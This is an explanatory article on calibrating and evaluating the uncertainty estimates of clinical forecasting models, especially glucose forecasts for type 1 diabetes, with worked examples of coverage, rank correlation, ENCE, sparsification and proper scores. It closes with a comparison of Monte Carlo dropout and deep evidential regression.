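# Does larger uncertainty mean larger error? Calibration of uncertainty in clinical forecasting models

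## What a clinical forecast says about its own uncertainty

Clinical forecasting models use statistics or machine learning to estimate a future medical quantity or the chance of a future event, such as a patient's glucose level in half an hour or death within five years. Doctors use them to plan treatment and advise patients, and people with diabetes use them through phone apps to decide whether to eat or inject insulin. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), researchers publish thousands of such models a year, and most give a single best estimate with no indication of how far off it may be.

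Some models also report their uncertainty. The CRASH and IMPACT calculators both estimate how a patient will fare after a traumatic brain injury, but CRASH gives an interval with its percentage, while IMPACT gives only the percentage. A statement of uncertainty is itself a prediction and can be wrong. The intervals may be too narrow, or the widest ones may belong to patients whose forecasts turn out to be accurate. Researchers check for these faults by comparing the reported uncertainty with the actual errors across many patients.

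### One glucose forecast

Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes wears a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that records glucose every few minutes. At noon, a model forecasts a glucose level of 110 mg/dL for 12:30, with σ = 15. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) presents models that make this kind of forecast from the previous three hours of glucose, insulin, carbohydrate and, in one version, heart-rate data. A level below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycemia, which in severe cases leads to convulsions and coma, and a level above 180 counts as hyperglycemia.

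The 110 is the point prediction, the model's single best estimate. The σ is a standard deviation, which measures the spread of plausible values around that estimate. Together they define a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of glucose values at 12:30. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), though some models use other shapes, about 68% of the probability lies within one σ of the center, between 95 and 125, and 95% lies within 1.96σ, between about 81 and 139. This wider range is a 95% prediction interval.

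At 12:30 the sensor reads 92. The absolute error is the distance between forecast and reading, regardless of direction: |110 − 92| = 18 mg/dL. The reading is inside the 95% interval but outside the 68% one, which is little evidence about whether σ was right. Judging σ takes a long run of forecasts, because errors vary widely even when σ is correct. If 15 were exactly the correct spread, the absolute error would average about 12, but one forecast in twenty would still miss by more than 29.

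Users of a marketed device see a simplified version of this. Accu-Chek's *How to use the Glucose Predict feature* explains how the device displays Roche's two-hour glucose forecast. A dotted line marks the best estimate, and vertical grey bars behind it mark the uncertainty, growing longer further into the forecast. The instructions warn that actual values "might still end outside of these bars" but do not give a percentage, so users cannot tell how often to expect this.

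### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome itself varies (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model is based on too little data or knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

Uncertainty is aleatoric when two patients with the same predictor values in the best possible model may still have different outcomes (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*). For example, *Clinical Usage and Potential Benefits of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Predict App* (Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024), a Roche-sponsored paper, describes the Accu-Chek app, whose algorithms cannot anticipate a meal that the user will eat in an hour. If two people have identical glucose curves until noon and then only one eats, no number of extra patients in the training data would let the model predict which one would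 eat.

The ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues gives an example of epistemic uncertainty. They trained the same type of model 100 times to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, each time on a different random sample of 400 patients from a large synthetic dataset that mimicked real hospital records. They then applied all 100 models to the same 100 real patients. The middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With training samples of 10,000, the average span for the same patients shrank to 0.04. Epistemic uncertainty also comes from the choice of model type and from differences between hospitals, and larger samples did much less to reduce the uncertainty from these sources.

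The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. If the person enters a planned lunch and the model can use it, some of the variation that was aleatoric becomes predictable. This helps make sense of conflicting advice about what a clinician should do. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, links aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguous cases that need further evaluation, and epistemic uncertainty to cases where the model should give no prediction. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025), which forecasts the course of Alzheimer's disease, recommends gathering more diagnostic information only when epistemic uncertainty is high. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, it says the clinician should tell the patient to expect a wide range of outcomes. The advice in *Before the Clinic* seems better founded on when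 to test, because a new test result is a new input and may resolve an ambiguous case. A new result helps less if the model was trained on few similar patients, although a clinician who sets the model aside may well want the test.

The reason for a model's uncertainty clearly affects what clinicians want to see. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights about an AI system that hands a drug decision to the clinician because its confidence is low. If the reason was that several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. If the reason was that the training data contained few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the summary, while 46.9%, still short of a majority, preferred the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system.

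The uncertainty itself can come from several families of methods:

- Dropout sampling repeats one prediction many times with random parts of the neural network switched off and measures the spread of the results.
- Ensembles consist of several separately trained models, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty.
- Evidential outputs are extra outputs of a single network that describe a whole distribution instead of one number.
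- Conformal intervals take their width from the model's past errors on held-out data, so as to reach a chosen coverage on average.
- Bootstrapping refits the model on many resampled copies of its training data and compares the resulting predictions.

Dropout sampling, ensembles and bootstrapping all measure disagreement among versions of a model, which by itself reflects only epistemic uncertainty. The versions may agree closely on a blood glucose forecast that turns out to be wrong because the patient eats lunch. For this reason, the Alzheimer's model combines dropout sampling with a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty.

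### Forecasts of numbers and forecasts of events

The Accu-Chek app makes both sorts of forecast. Its two-hour curve predicts numbers. Glatzer and colleagues describe how the app also warns of a high risk of low glucose within the next 30 minutes and, at bedtime, estimates the risk of low glucose over the following seven hours. These last two forecast an event that either happens or doesn't.

A predictive distribution for a number also gives the probability of an event, such as glucose falling below 70 (hypoglycemia). If the distribution is normal and the point prediction is 110, that probability is about 0.4% when σ = 15 and about 9% when σ = 30. The predicted risk of hypoglycemia is more than twenty times higher with the larger σ, even though the point prediction is the same.

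A forecast probability is harder to check against what happened than a forecast quantity. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death within five years at 0.3. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the forecast will differ from the outcome by 0.7 or 0.3, and neither difference shows that the forecast was wrong. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might tell the patient that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 would die within five years and 70 would live. The 0.3 already includes the uncertainty about which group the patient belongs to. Researchers often express this uncertainty as the entropy of the probability, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Uncertainty about the event is therefore greatest at a forecast of 0.5, even if the model is excellent. Calibration for such forecasts applies to groups of patients, so about 30% of all patients with a forecast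 of 0.3 should have the event.

A predicted probability can also have its own interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, the CRASH calculator gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval describes how much the estimate could have differed if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients. It is not a prediction interval for the outcome, which can only be 0 or 1, both outside the interval. If the interval around the same estimate ran from 0.081 to 0.891, a doctor would have little basis for a decision.

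Researchers never observe a patient's true probability, so they cannot count how often such intervals contain it, as they can with intervals for glucose. More fundamentally, Barreñada and colleagues point out that a patient's risk is the frequency of the event in a group with the same predictor values, so choosing different predictors places the patient in a different group with a different risk. A model may be well calibrated for groups even though its estimate for one member remains highly uncertain.

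### Coverage, error tracking and harm

For the glucose forecast of 110 with σ = 15, "is the uncertainty any good?" can mean three things.

One test of a forecast's intervals is coverage, the share of later readings that fall inside them. Over thousands of forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the readings. If they contain only 80%, they are too narrow, and if they contain nearly all, they are wider than necessary. When coverage is good, a person or clinician can trust an interval as it stands. For example, the range from 81 to 139 lies between the thresholds for low and high glucose, so there is little reason to eat or inject as a precaution.

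Coverage is an average, however, so it can be correct overall even when the intervals are too wide for some forecasts and too narrow for others. For example, a model could attach the same interval, ±33 mg/dL, to every forecast. Half its forecasts might fall in quiet nights, when the errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg/dL, and half after meals, when the standard deviation is 20 mg/dL. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval contains practically every night reading and about 90% of those after meals, or 95% overall. This matches the stated coverage, but σ is the same for every forecast, so it can't be used to tell which ones are likely to miss.

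Error tracking is the extent to which forecasts with larger σ have larger errors, for example whether forecasts with σ = 30 usually end further from the reading than forecasts with σ = 15. It depends only on the order of the σ values. Halving every σ of a perfectly calibrated model would keep that order, but the supposed 95% intervals would then contain only about 67% of the readings.

When a forecast's uncertainty tracks its error, a clinician or a device can sort cases, accepting some forecasts and reviewing or withholding others. *Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management* reports that the diabetes app One Drop withheld glucose forecasts when their standard error exceeded 80 mg/dL. In the prescribing survey, 67.4% of clinicians would not permit an AI system to prescribe unless it passed cases below a set confidence level to a clinician. Such a filter works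 only if low confidence coincides with wrong decisions. Calibration matters too, because it makes the chosen confidence level correspond to the actual chance of a correct decision.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER gives no risk score for patients unlike those in its training data and labels them "indeterminate". It did this in roughly 20% of the prediction windows of patients without sepsis and 8% of those of patients with it. The researchers acknowledged that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score.

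*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version installed in two emergency departments. A score of 0.75 or more sets off an alarm immediately. For scores from 0.5 up to 0.75, which the researchers call the high-uncertainty region, a language model first searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. In a test on past patients, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% with the original model to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases found barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. "Uncertainty" here means only closeness to the alarm threshold, and the notes added new information, so the gain supports reviewing borderline cases more than it supports any particular measure of σ.

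The remaining question is whether a larger σ goes with greater danger to the patient. Suppose two forecasts both miss by 30 mg/dL. One predicts 220 and the reading is 250, which is high either way. The other predicts 90 and the reading is 60, so the person has hypoglycemia that the forecast did not predict. σ may have been the same for both. Clinicians have developed error grids that sort pairs of predicted and actual values into clinical risk zones.

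An alarm must reflect danger, and it can do this by using σ together with the point prediction. Tan and McBeth show a case where the predicted glucose stayed above 70 while the real level fell below it. The band of one σ around the prediction reached below 70, so a device that checked the band could have raised an alarm. Under the same rule, a forecast of 110 with σ = 15 causes no alarm because the band stops at 95, but a forecast of 80 with the same σ does because its band reaches 65. The rule also causes false alarms, since on a normal curve the forecast of 80 carries only a 25% chance of a reading below 70.

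Accu-Chek uses a simpler rule: users may act on predictions for the next 45 minutes, but should only watch and prepare for anything predicted later. The cut-off is the same on a quiet night as after a heavy meal, although the company warns that strong swings in glucose beforehand make the forecast less accurate.

The three answers can differ widely, as they do for one of Tan and McBeth's models. In its 30-minute forecasts, the observed coverage differed from the stated coverage by 3 percentage points on average. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical order, was 0.68 between σ and the absolute error but 0.208 between σ and the clinical risk zone. The stated coverage was close to accurate and larger σ values tended to accompany larger errors, but a user who took a large σ as a sign of danger, or a small one as a sign of safety, would often have been mistaken.

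## How agreement between uncertainty and error is measured

Suppose a model makes ten glucose forecasts, with absolute errors between 2 and 40 mg/dL. The table lists these errors with three sets of σ that the model might have reported. Set A has the same σ throughout, set B mostly has larger σ for larger errors, and set C has roughly the reverse. Real evaluations use thousands of forecasts, but ten are enough to see how each measure works.

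| Absolute error (mg/dL) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ in set A | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| σ in set B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| σ in set C | 35 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

### Coverage at several levels

Nominal coverage is the stated percentage of errors that fall inside an interval, and empirical coverage is the observed percentage. The nominal values below are for a normal distribution. An error exactly on the edge of an interval counts as inside.

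| Interval around the prediction | Nominal coverage | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± half a σ | 38% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| ± one σ | 68% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ± two σ | 95% | 90% | 100% | 80% |

All three sets look well calibrated at one σ. At two σ, set C covers only 80% of outcomes, because its intervals for the two largest errors, 28 and 40 mg/dL, extend only 16 and 12 mg/dL from the prediction. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated model would cover eight or fewer of ten outcomes about 7% of the time. At three σ, where nominal coverage is 99.7%, set C still covers only 80%. A calibrated model would cover that few outcomes about three times in 10,000.

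Set B's fault appears only at half a σ. Its ten errors all lie between 0.67 and 1.14 times their σ, so none falls within half a σ. If the errors came from normal distributions with these σ, about four of the ten would.

The mean calibration error combines several levels in one number:

mean calibration error = average over the chosen levels of |empirical coverage − nominal coverage|

Tan and McBeth used this measure for their glucose forecasts. With the one-σ and two-σ levels together, the measure is 3.6 percentage points for set A, 3.1 for set B and 8.6 for set C. Adding the half-σ level changes the values to 3.0, 14.9 and 9.6 and moves set B from best to worst. Results from studies that chose different levels are therefore hard to compare.

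Coverage of central intervals also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If all ten readings were above their predictions, the table would look the same. *GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for glucose forecasting, used a measure that detects such one-sided errors. For each probability p, it calculated the share of readings below the value that the model predicted they would fall below with probability p. Half the readings should fall below the median forecast, but none would if the forecasts were always too low. *GlucoBench* then added up the squared differences between these shares and p, so the total also grows with the number of probability levels.

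### Average coverage and coverage within groups

Coverage over all forecasts is average coverage, which statisticians call marginal. Group coverage is the same fraction within one group, such as patients over 70 or forecasts made after meals. Conditional coverage is stricter still and requires the stated percentage for every combination of predictor values:

- average coverage = P(outcome in interval)
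- group coverage = P(outcome in interval, given that the forecast belongs to the group)
- conditional coverage = P(outcome in interval, given the exact predictor values)

In the earlier example of quiet nights and meals, σ was the same for every forecast, and opposite faults canceled in the average. They can also cancel when σ varies. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of measures for chemistry models, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated errors that were 25% too large where σ was small and 20% too small where σ was large. If the errors were normally distributed, one-σ intervals would cover about 58% of outcomes in the first group and 79% in the second. With groups of equal size, the average would be 68%, the nominal value.

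Grouping by σ exposes this fault, but a model that is calibrated across those groups can still be miscalibrated for one hospital, diagnosis or time of day. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) uses the term consistency for calibration across groups with different σ, and adaptivity for calibration across groups that differ in something else.

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that no method can guarantee conditional coverage from a finite sample without further assumptions. Researchers therefore check coverage within groups, and small groups give noisy results. When true coverage is 95%, the standard error of measured coverage is about 2 percentage points for 100 independent forecasts and 5 points for 20. Successive readings from one patient are not independent, so the real standard error is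 usually larger.

Some researchers also group patients by the outcome itself. In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for models that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They report generally poorer calibration within the two outcome groups than overall, but even a model that is well calibrated overall can be poorly calibrated within groups defined only by the outcome.

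### When shorter intervals are not better

A wide enough interval covers everything, so developers of conformal methods usually report average interval length along with coverage. Among methods with the same coverage, they prefer the one with the shortest intervals. Min and colleagues criticize this practice with an example of two doctors, Alice and Bob. Sixty percent of patients recover from a treatment within 4 years, and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient to expect recovery in 0 to 4 years. Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients 0 to 5 years, and the others that they will recover immediately.

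Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 80% = 60%). Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4, so Bob does better by the usual standard, which prefers shorter intervals when coverage is equal. But he misinforms a quarter of his patients, and the same patient might get a different answer on another day.

Bob's trick, which gives some cases an empty interval at random and the rest a somewhat wider one, works with any conformal method. Min and colleagues tried it on ten public datasets, after adding an artificial bias to the outcomes to imitate a badly specified model. Average interval length fell in nine of them while coverage stayed near 90%, but most reductions were small, such as from 20.46 to 19.59 in a dataset on bicycle rentals. They also prove that the trick lengthens intervals if the scores that determine the width follow a normal distribution.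 They warn that randomness in a model's training could have a similar effect, but do not claim that existing methods use the trick.

Group coverage doesn't rule out this problem, because Bob's lottery ignores the patients' characteristics. Min and colleagues propose an additional measure, interval stability, which is the variance in an interval's length across repeated runs of the same method on the same patient, averaged over patients. It is zero for every method without randomness, including useless ones, so it detects only this problem.

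The interval score is a broader safeguard, because it takes account of how far the misses are from the interval. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, define it for an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α as

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

Lower scores are better. With α = 0.4, Alice's average score is lower than Bob's for every distribution of recovery times that fits the two percentages.

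### Rank correlation and the effect of scaling

Error tracking is usually a matter of Spearman's ρ. Researchers rank the forecasts by σ and again by absolute error, with ties sharing their average rank, and then correlate the two lists of ranks:

ρ = covariance of the two lists of ranks / product of their standard deviations

For set B, ρ is 0.997, which is below 1 only because the errors of 15 and 20 have the same σ. For set C, ρ is −0.98. For set A, ρ is undefined because all the σ values are equal, so the formula would divide by zero. The method also works for models that give intervals without a σ. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), which predicts lesion size on later scans, ranks forecasts by the width of their intervals.

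Halving every σ in set B leaves ρ at 0.997, but coverage within one σ falls from 70% to zero, and coverage within two σ falls from 100% to 70%. Multiplying every σ by any positive constant preserves ρ, so good error tracking does not imply good coverage. Set A shows that coverage can also be good when error tracking is poor.

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that ρ stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of σ. Many forms of recalibration preserve this order, so they can correct the coverage of a model like the halved set B but cannot improve its ranking.

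### Why a perfect model has a correlation below 1

Suppose every σ is exactly right. Each error is then σz, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and does not depend on σ. The absolute error, σ|z|, can be tiny even when σ is large, because z can be close to zero.

The resulting correlation depends on how much σ varies. Let σ have mean m and standard deviation cm, so that c is its coefficient of variation. The mean of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.798, and its variance is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. It follows that

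- covariance of σ and |error| = 0.798c²m²
- variance of |error| = m²(1 + c²) − (0.798m)² = m²(0.363 + c²)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, cm and m√(0.363 + c²), gives

Pearson correlation = 0.798c / √(0.363 + c²)

This correlation is about 0.31 when c = 0.25, 0.51 when c = 0.5 and 0.68 when c = 1, and it never exceeds 0.798. A low correlation may therefore mean only that all the cases are about equally hard to predict. In set B, c is 0.67, so the formula gives 0.59. The σ in set B rank the errors far better than exactly correct σ normally could, which is another sign that they do not describe normal errors.

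Spearman's ρ has no such simple formula, and it can approach 1 if σ varies by several orders of magnitude. For moderate variation, the two coefficients are similar. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors from correct σ and found a ρ of 0.55 over a wide range of σ but only 0.31 when σ ran from 0.5 to 1.5, where the formula gives 0.35. Ties reduce the maximum further, and they are common with clinical risk zones because most forecasts fall in the same zone.

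Averaging, by contrast, raises ρ. When Rasmussen and colleagues took the mean of 100 simulated errors at each σ, ρ rose from 0.55 to 0.99 because chance variation in the errors canceled out. This makes some published values hard to compare. In *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found ρ between 0.64 and 0.76, but they correlated mean uncertainty with mean error over each segment of radiation treatment. Tan and McBeth's 0.68 for glucose forecasts was calculated without such averaging, so it may be the better result.

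Rasmussen and colleagues suggest comparing ρ with a simulated reference value. They draw random errors from the model's own σ, calculate ρ, and repeat this about 1,000 times. A model for the ionization energy of metal compounds had a ρ of 0.41, below its reference value of 0.56. A model for how molecules divide between oil and water had a ρ of 0.23, above its reference value of 0.13, which was low because the model's σ were too similar to one another. Linear recalibration raised the reference value to 0.24 and left ρ at 0.23, so the second model's σ then matched its errors better than the first model's did, despite the lower ρ.

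Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against using ρ. In one of their simulations, ρ was only 0.03 even for the true σ. But σ had a c of 0.48 in that simulation, and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 for that value. The low ρ therefore seems more likely to come from a mistake in the calculation than from a defect in ρ itself.

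### Comparing σ with the size of errors

Expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) compares σ with the errors of forecasts that have similar σ. Researchers sort the forecasts by σ and divide them into bins. In each bin they calculate the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ². The two should be equal, and ENCE is the average relative gap:

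ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

With two bins of five forecasts each, set B has an RMV of 6.8 and an RMSE of 5.9 in the lower bin, and an RMV of 23.2 and an RMSE of 25.1 in the upper bin, which gives an ENCE of 0.11. Set C has an RMV of 11.4 and an RMSE of 25.1 in the lower bin, and an RMV of 24.1 and an RMSE of 5.9 in the upper bin, which gives an ENCE of 0.98.

All forecasts in set A have the same σ, so they fall into one bin, with an RMV of 16 and an RMSE of 18.2. The set's ENCE of 0.14 is almost as good as that of set B, although a clinician could not use σ in set A to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Swapping σ values among the forecasts in a bin would also leave ENCE unchanged.

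ENCE also depends on the number of bins. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows that for well-calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With more bins, each bin holds fewer forecasts and its RMSE is noisier. This noise doesn't cancel, because ENCE averages absolute differences. For 1,500 normally distributed errors with correct σ, ENCE would be about 0.06 with 15 bins and 0.11 with 60.

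Papers also define ENCE differently. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* squares RMV and RMSE before comparing them. If σ is half the typical error everywhere, ENCE is 1 by the usual formula and 3 with the squared values.

### Removing the most uncertain forecasts

A sparsification curve shows how much discarding uncertain forecasts would reduce error. It plots the mean absolute error of the remaining forecasts as those with the largest σ are removed a few at a time. The ten forecasts in the example have a mean absolute error of 14.2 mg/dL. Removing the most uncertain half lowers this to 5.4 for set B and raises it to 23.0 for set C. In set A the choice can only be random, so the expected error stays at 14.2.

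Many researchers summarize the curve by comparing it with an "oracle" curve, which is made by removing the forecasts with the largest errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues divide both curves by the mean error of all forecasts before comparing them, and recommend AUSE as a replacement for ρ.

Pernot (2022) argues in *Confidence curves for UQ validation* that the oracle is an unrealistic standard. Matching it would require knowing the size of each forecast's error in advance, so even a model with exactly correct σ falls short. He replaces the oracle with a reference curve, with a 95% band, computed from errors simulated using the model's own σ. If the actual curve leaves the band, the σ do not fit the errors. This reference depends on the size of σ, so it can reveal poor calibration, which the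 oracle cannot. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) also recommends this reference and advises plotting the RMSE, because the reference curve for the mean absolute error changes with the assumed shape of the error distribution.

A model's accuracy can also affect its AUSE. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating distances from single images, points out that a more accurate model can have a lower AUSE even when its uncertainty is no better correlated with its errors. It therefore recommends ρ over AUSE, while Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend the reverse. Dividing by the overall mean error, as they do, removes the effect if one model's errors are a fixed fraction of the other's.

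Selective prediction curves show the share of failures among the accepted forecasts:

failure rate at threshold t = failures with σ ≤ t / all forecasts with σ ≤ t

The curve plots this rate against the share of forecasts accepted. If an error above 15 mg/dL counts as a failure, all three sets have a failure rate of 30% when the user accepts every forecast. Accepting only the half with the smallest σ reduces the rate to zero in set B but doubles it to 60% in set C. This may be the most practical measure for a clinic, provided that researchers choose the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another, as Schneider and colleagues did. Like ρ, the curve depends only on the order of the σ values, so it does not show whether the intervals are the right width.

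### Calibration of predicted probabilities

For events, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group patients with similar predicted probabilities and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who had the event:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average prediction − event rate|

If 30% of all patients have the event, a model that assigns 0.3 to everyone has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions don't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

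Machine learning researchers often calculate ECE by comparing the probability the model assigns to the more likely outcome with the share of correct predictions. This version can miss errors that matter to patients. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 80% and an actual event rate of 70%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 20% and an actual rate of 10%. Both predicted risks are 10 points too high. The model's confidence is 80% in both groups, and its predictions are correct for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. Average accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as the confidence, so the ECE is zero.

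Some studies use uncertainty calibration error, which compares the entropy of predictions with the share that are wrong. Bench and colleagues warn that these two quantities are not equivalent. A correctly predicted risk of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but predicting "no event" for such patients is wrong only 30% of the time. In one of their models, recalibration improved expected calibration error from 0.071 to 0.048 but worsened uncertainty calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124.

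### Proper scores

A proper score has its best expected value when the forecast equals the true distribution, so a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting anything else. The scores below assess accuracy and uncertainty together, and lower values are better.

For events, the Brier score is the average of (g − y)², where g is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The model that gives everyone a risk of 0.3 scores 0.21. A model that correctly assigned 0.1 to half of the same patients and 0.5 to the other half would score 0.17. ECE is zero for both, so only the Brier score reflects the better separation. The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. If 1% of patients have it, giving everyone a risk of 0.01 yields a score of about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the predictions are useless for telling patients apart.

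For numbers, a common choice is the negative log likelihood. With a normal distribution it is

average of [½(error/σ)² + ln σ + ½ ln 2π]

The first term is large when σ is too small for the error, and the second grows with σ. The score is 4.34 for set A, 3.76 for set B and 6.77 for set C. A single forecast in set C, with an error of 40 and a σ of 6, accounts for 71% of the set's total squared term. The score also has no natural zero, and converting glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L would lower it by about 2.9. Rasmussen and colleagues note that an accurate model with random σ can score better than a less accurate model with good σ.

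The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to single misses. It compares F(t), the model's probability that the outcome is at most t, with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast, and it equals the absolute error for a prediction given without uncertainty. It averages 10.2 mg/dL for set A, 8.6 for set B and 12.1 for set C. Without any σ the average would be 14.2, so even the backwards σ values of set C improve the score. A good CRPS therefore does not prove that a user can rely on differences between σ values.

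These measures often disagree on real data too. Wibbeke and colleagues trained models on 16 real datasets and applied four recalibration methods. For nearly every combination, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so researchers could make a method look successful by choosing which measure to report.

In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues took correct values of σ and reduced them all by 10%. Coverage-based measures almost always detected the change, while proper scores generally did not. The formula for the log likelihood shows why. Multiplying a correct σ by k raises the expected score by ln k + ½(1/k² − 1), which is only 0.012 for k = 0.9, although coverage at one σ falls from 68% to 63%. For k = 0.5 the increase is 0.81. They judge ENCE the most dependable measure overall, but they did not test rank correlation or sparsification, and ENCE alone would not show that set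 A is useless for deciding which forecasts to review.

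## Glucose forecasts from neural networks: two kinds of uncertainty compared

Tan and McBeth compared two of the methods introduced earlier, dropout sampling (also called Monte Carlo dropout) and evidential outputs (specifically, deep evidential regression). Evidential regression did much better on both coverage and error tracking. However, the dropout models could not represent noise in the outcome, and the correlation of 0.68 between σ and error is probably due in large part to forecasts getting harder further ahead.

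### The data and the models

The data come from HUPA-UCM, a public dataset of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers in Madrid recorded each person's glucose, insulin, meals and activity for at least two weeks of ordinary life. Each forecast uses the previous three hours of data, divided into 36 five-minute intervals. Each interval has four values: glucose, carbohydrates, bolus insulin (doses people take for meals or to correct high glucose) and one of heart rate, step count, calories burned or basal insulin. The networks predict glucose every five minutes, so a 30-minute forecast has six values and a one-hour forecast has twelve.

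Tan and McBeth split each person's record by time. They trained on the first 60%, used the next 20% to choose settings and tested on the last 20%. This keeps later readings out of the training data, but all 25 people appear in both training and testing.

The neural networks were LSTMs, GRUs and Transformers. LSTMs and GRUs process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, while Transformers compare the steps with one another directly. Each type had a plain version, a dropout version and an evidential version. The baseline was Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model whose σ combines residual noise with uncertainty about the model's weights.

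### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, credit Gal and Ghahramani with showing in 2016 that leaving it on gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The procedure is:

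1. Enter the patient's last three hours of data.
2. Set a random selection of internal values to zero and record the forecast.
3. Repeat with the same data and a new random selection, often dozens of times.
4. Use the mean of the forecasts as the point prediction and their standard deviation as σ.

Suppose five passes give 104, 108, 110, 113 and 115 mg/dL. The mean is 110 and σ is 3.8, so the 95% interval runs from about 102 to 118. A sensor reading of 92, as in the earlier example, would fall far below that interval.

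In the LSTM and GRU networks, the only dropout layer comes just before the final layer, which adds up internal values h with weights w. If the software zeroes each value with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, as is standard, the variance across passes is

σ² = p/(1 − p) × sum of w²h²

In this formula, past errors and the number of similar cases in the training data can affect σ only through w and h. The developers also choose p, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 triples σ for the same weights. Tan and McBeth report neither their dropout rate nor their number of passes.

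### Deep evidential regression

In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. For each future time, the network outputs four numbers: γ, ν, α and β.

The method treats the future reading as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance s² are both unknown. The four outputs describe which values are plausible:

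- μ follows a normal distribution with mean γ and variance s²/ν.
- s² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown variances, with parameters α and β.

The point prediction is γ. A large ν means that the network's output is confident about the mean, a large α means that it is confident about the variance, and β sets the overall scale. Averaging over all possible values of μ and s² gives a t-distribution for the reading, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its variance has two parts:

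- aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic variance = β/((α − 1)ν)

The sum of the two is the square of the predictive uncertainty:

σ² = (1 + 1/ν)β/(α − 1)

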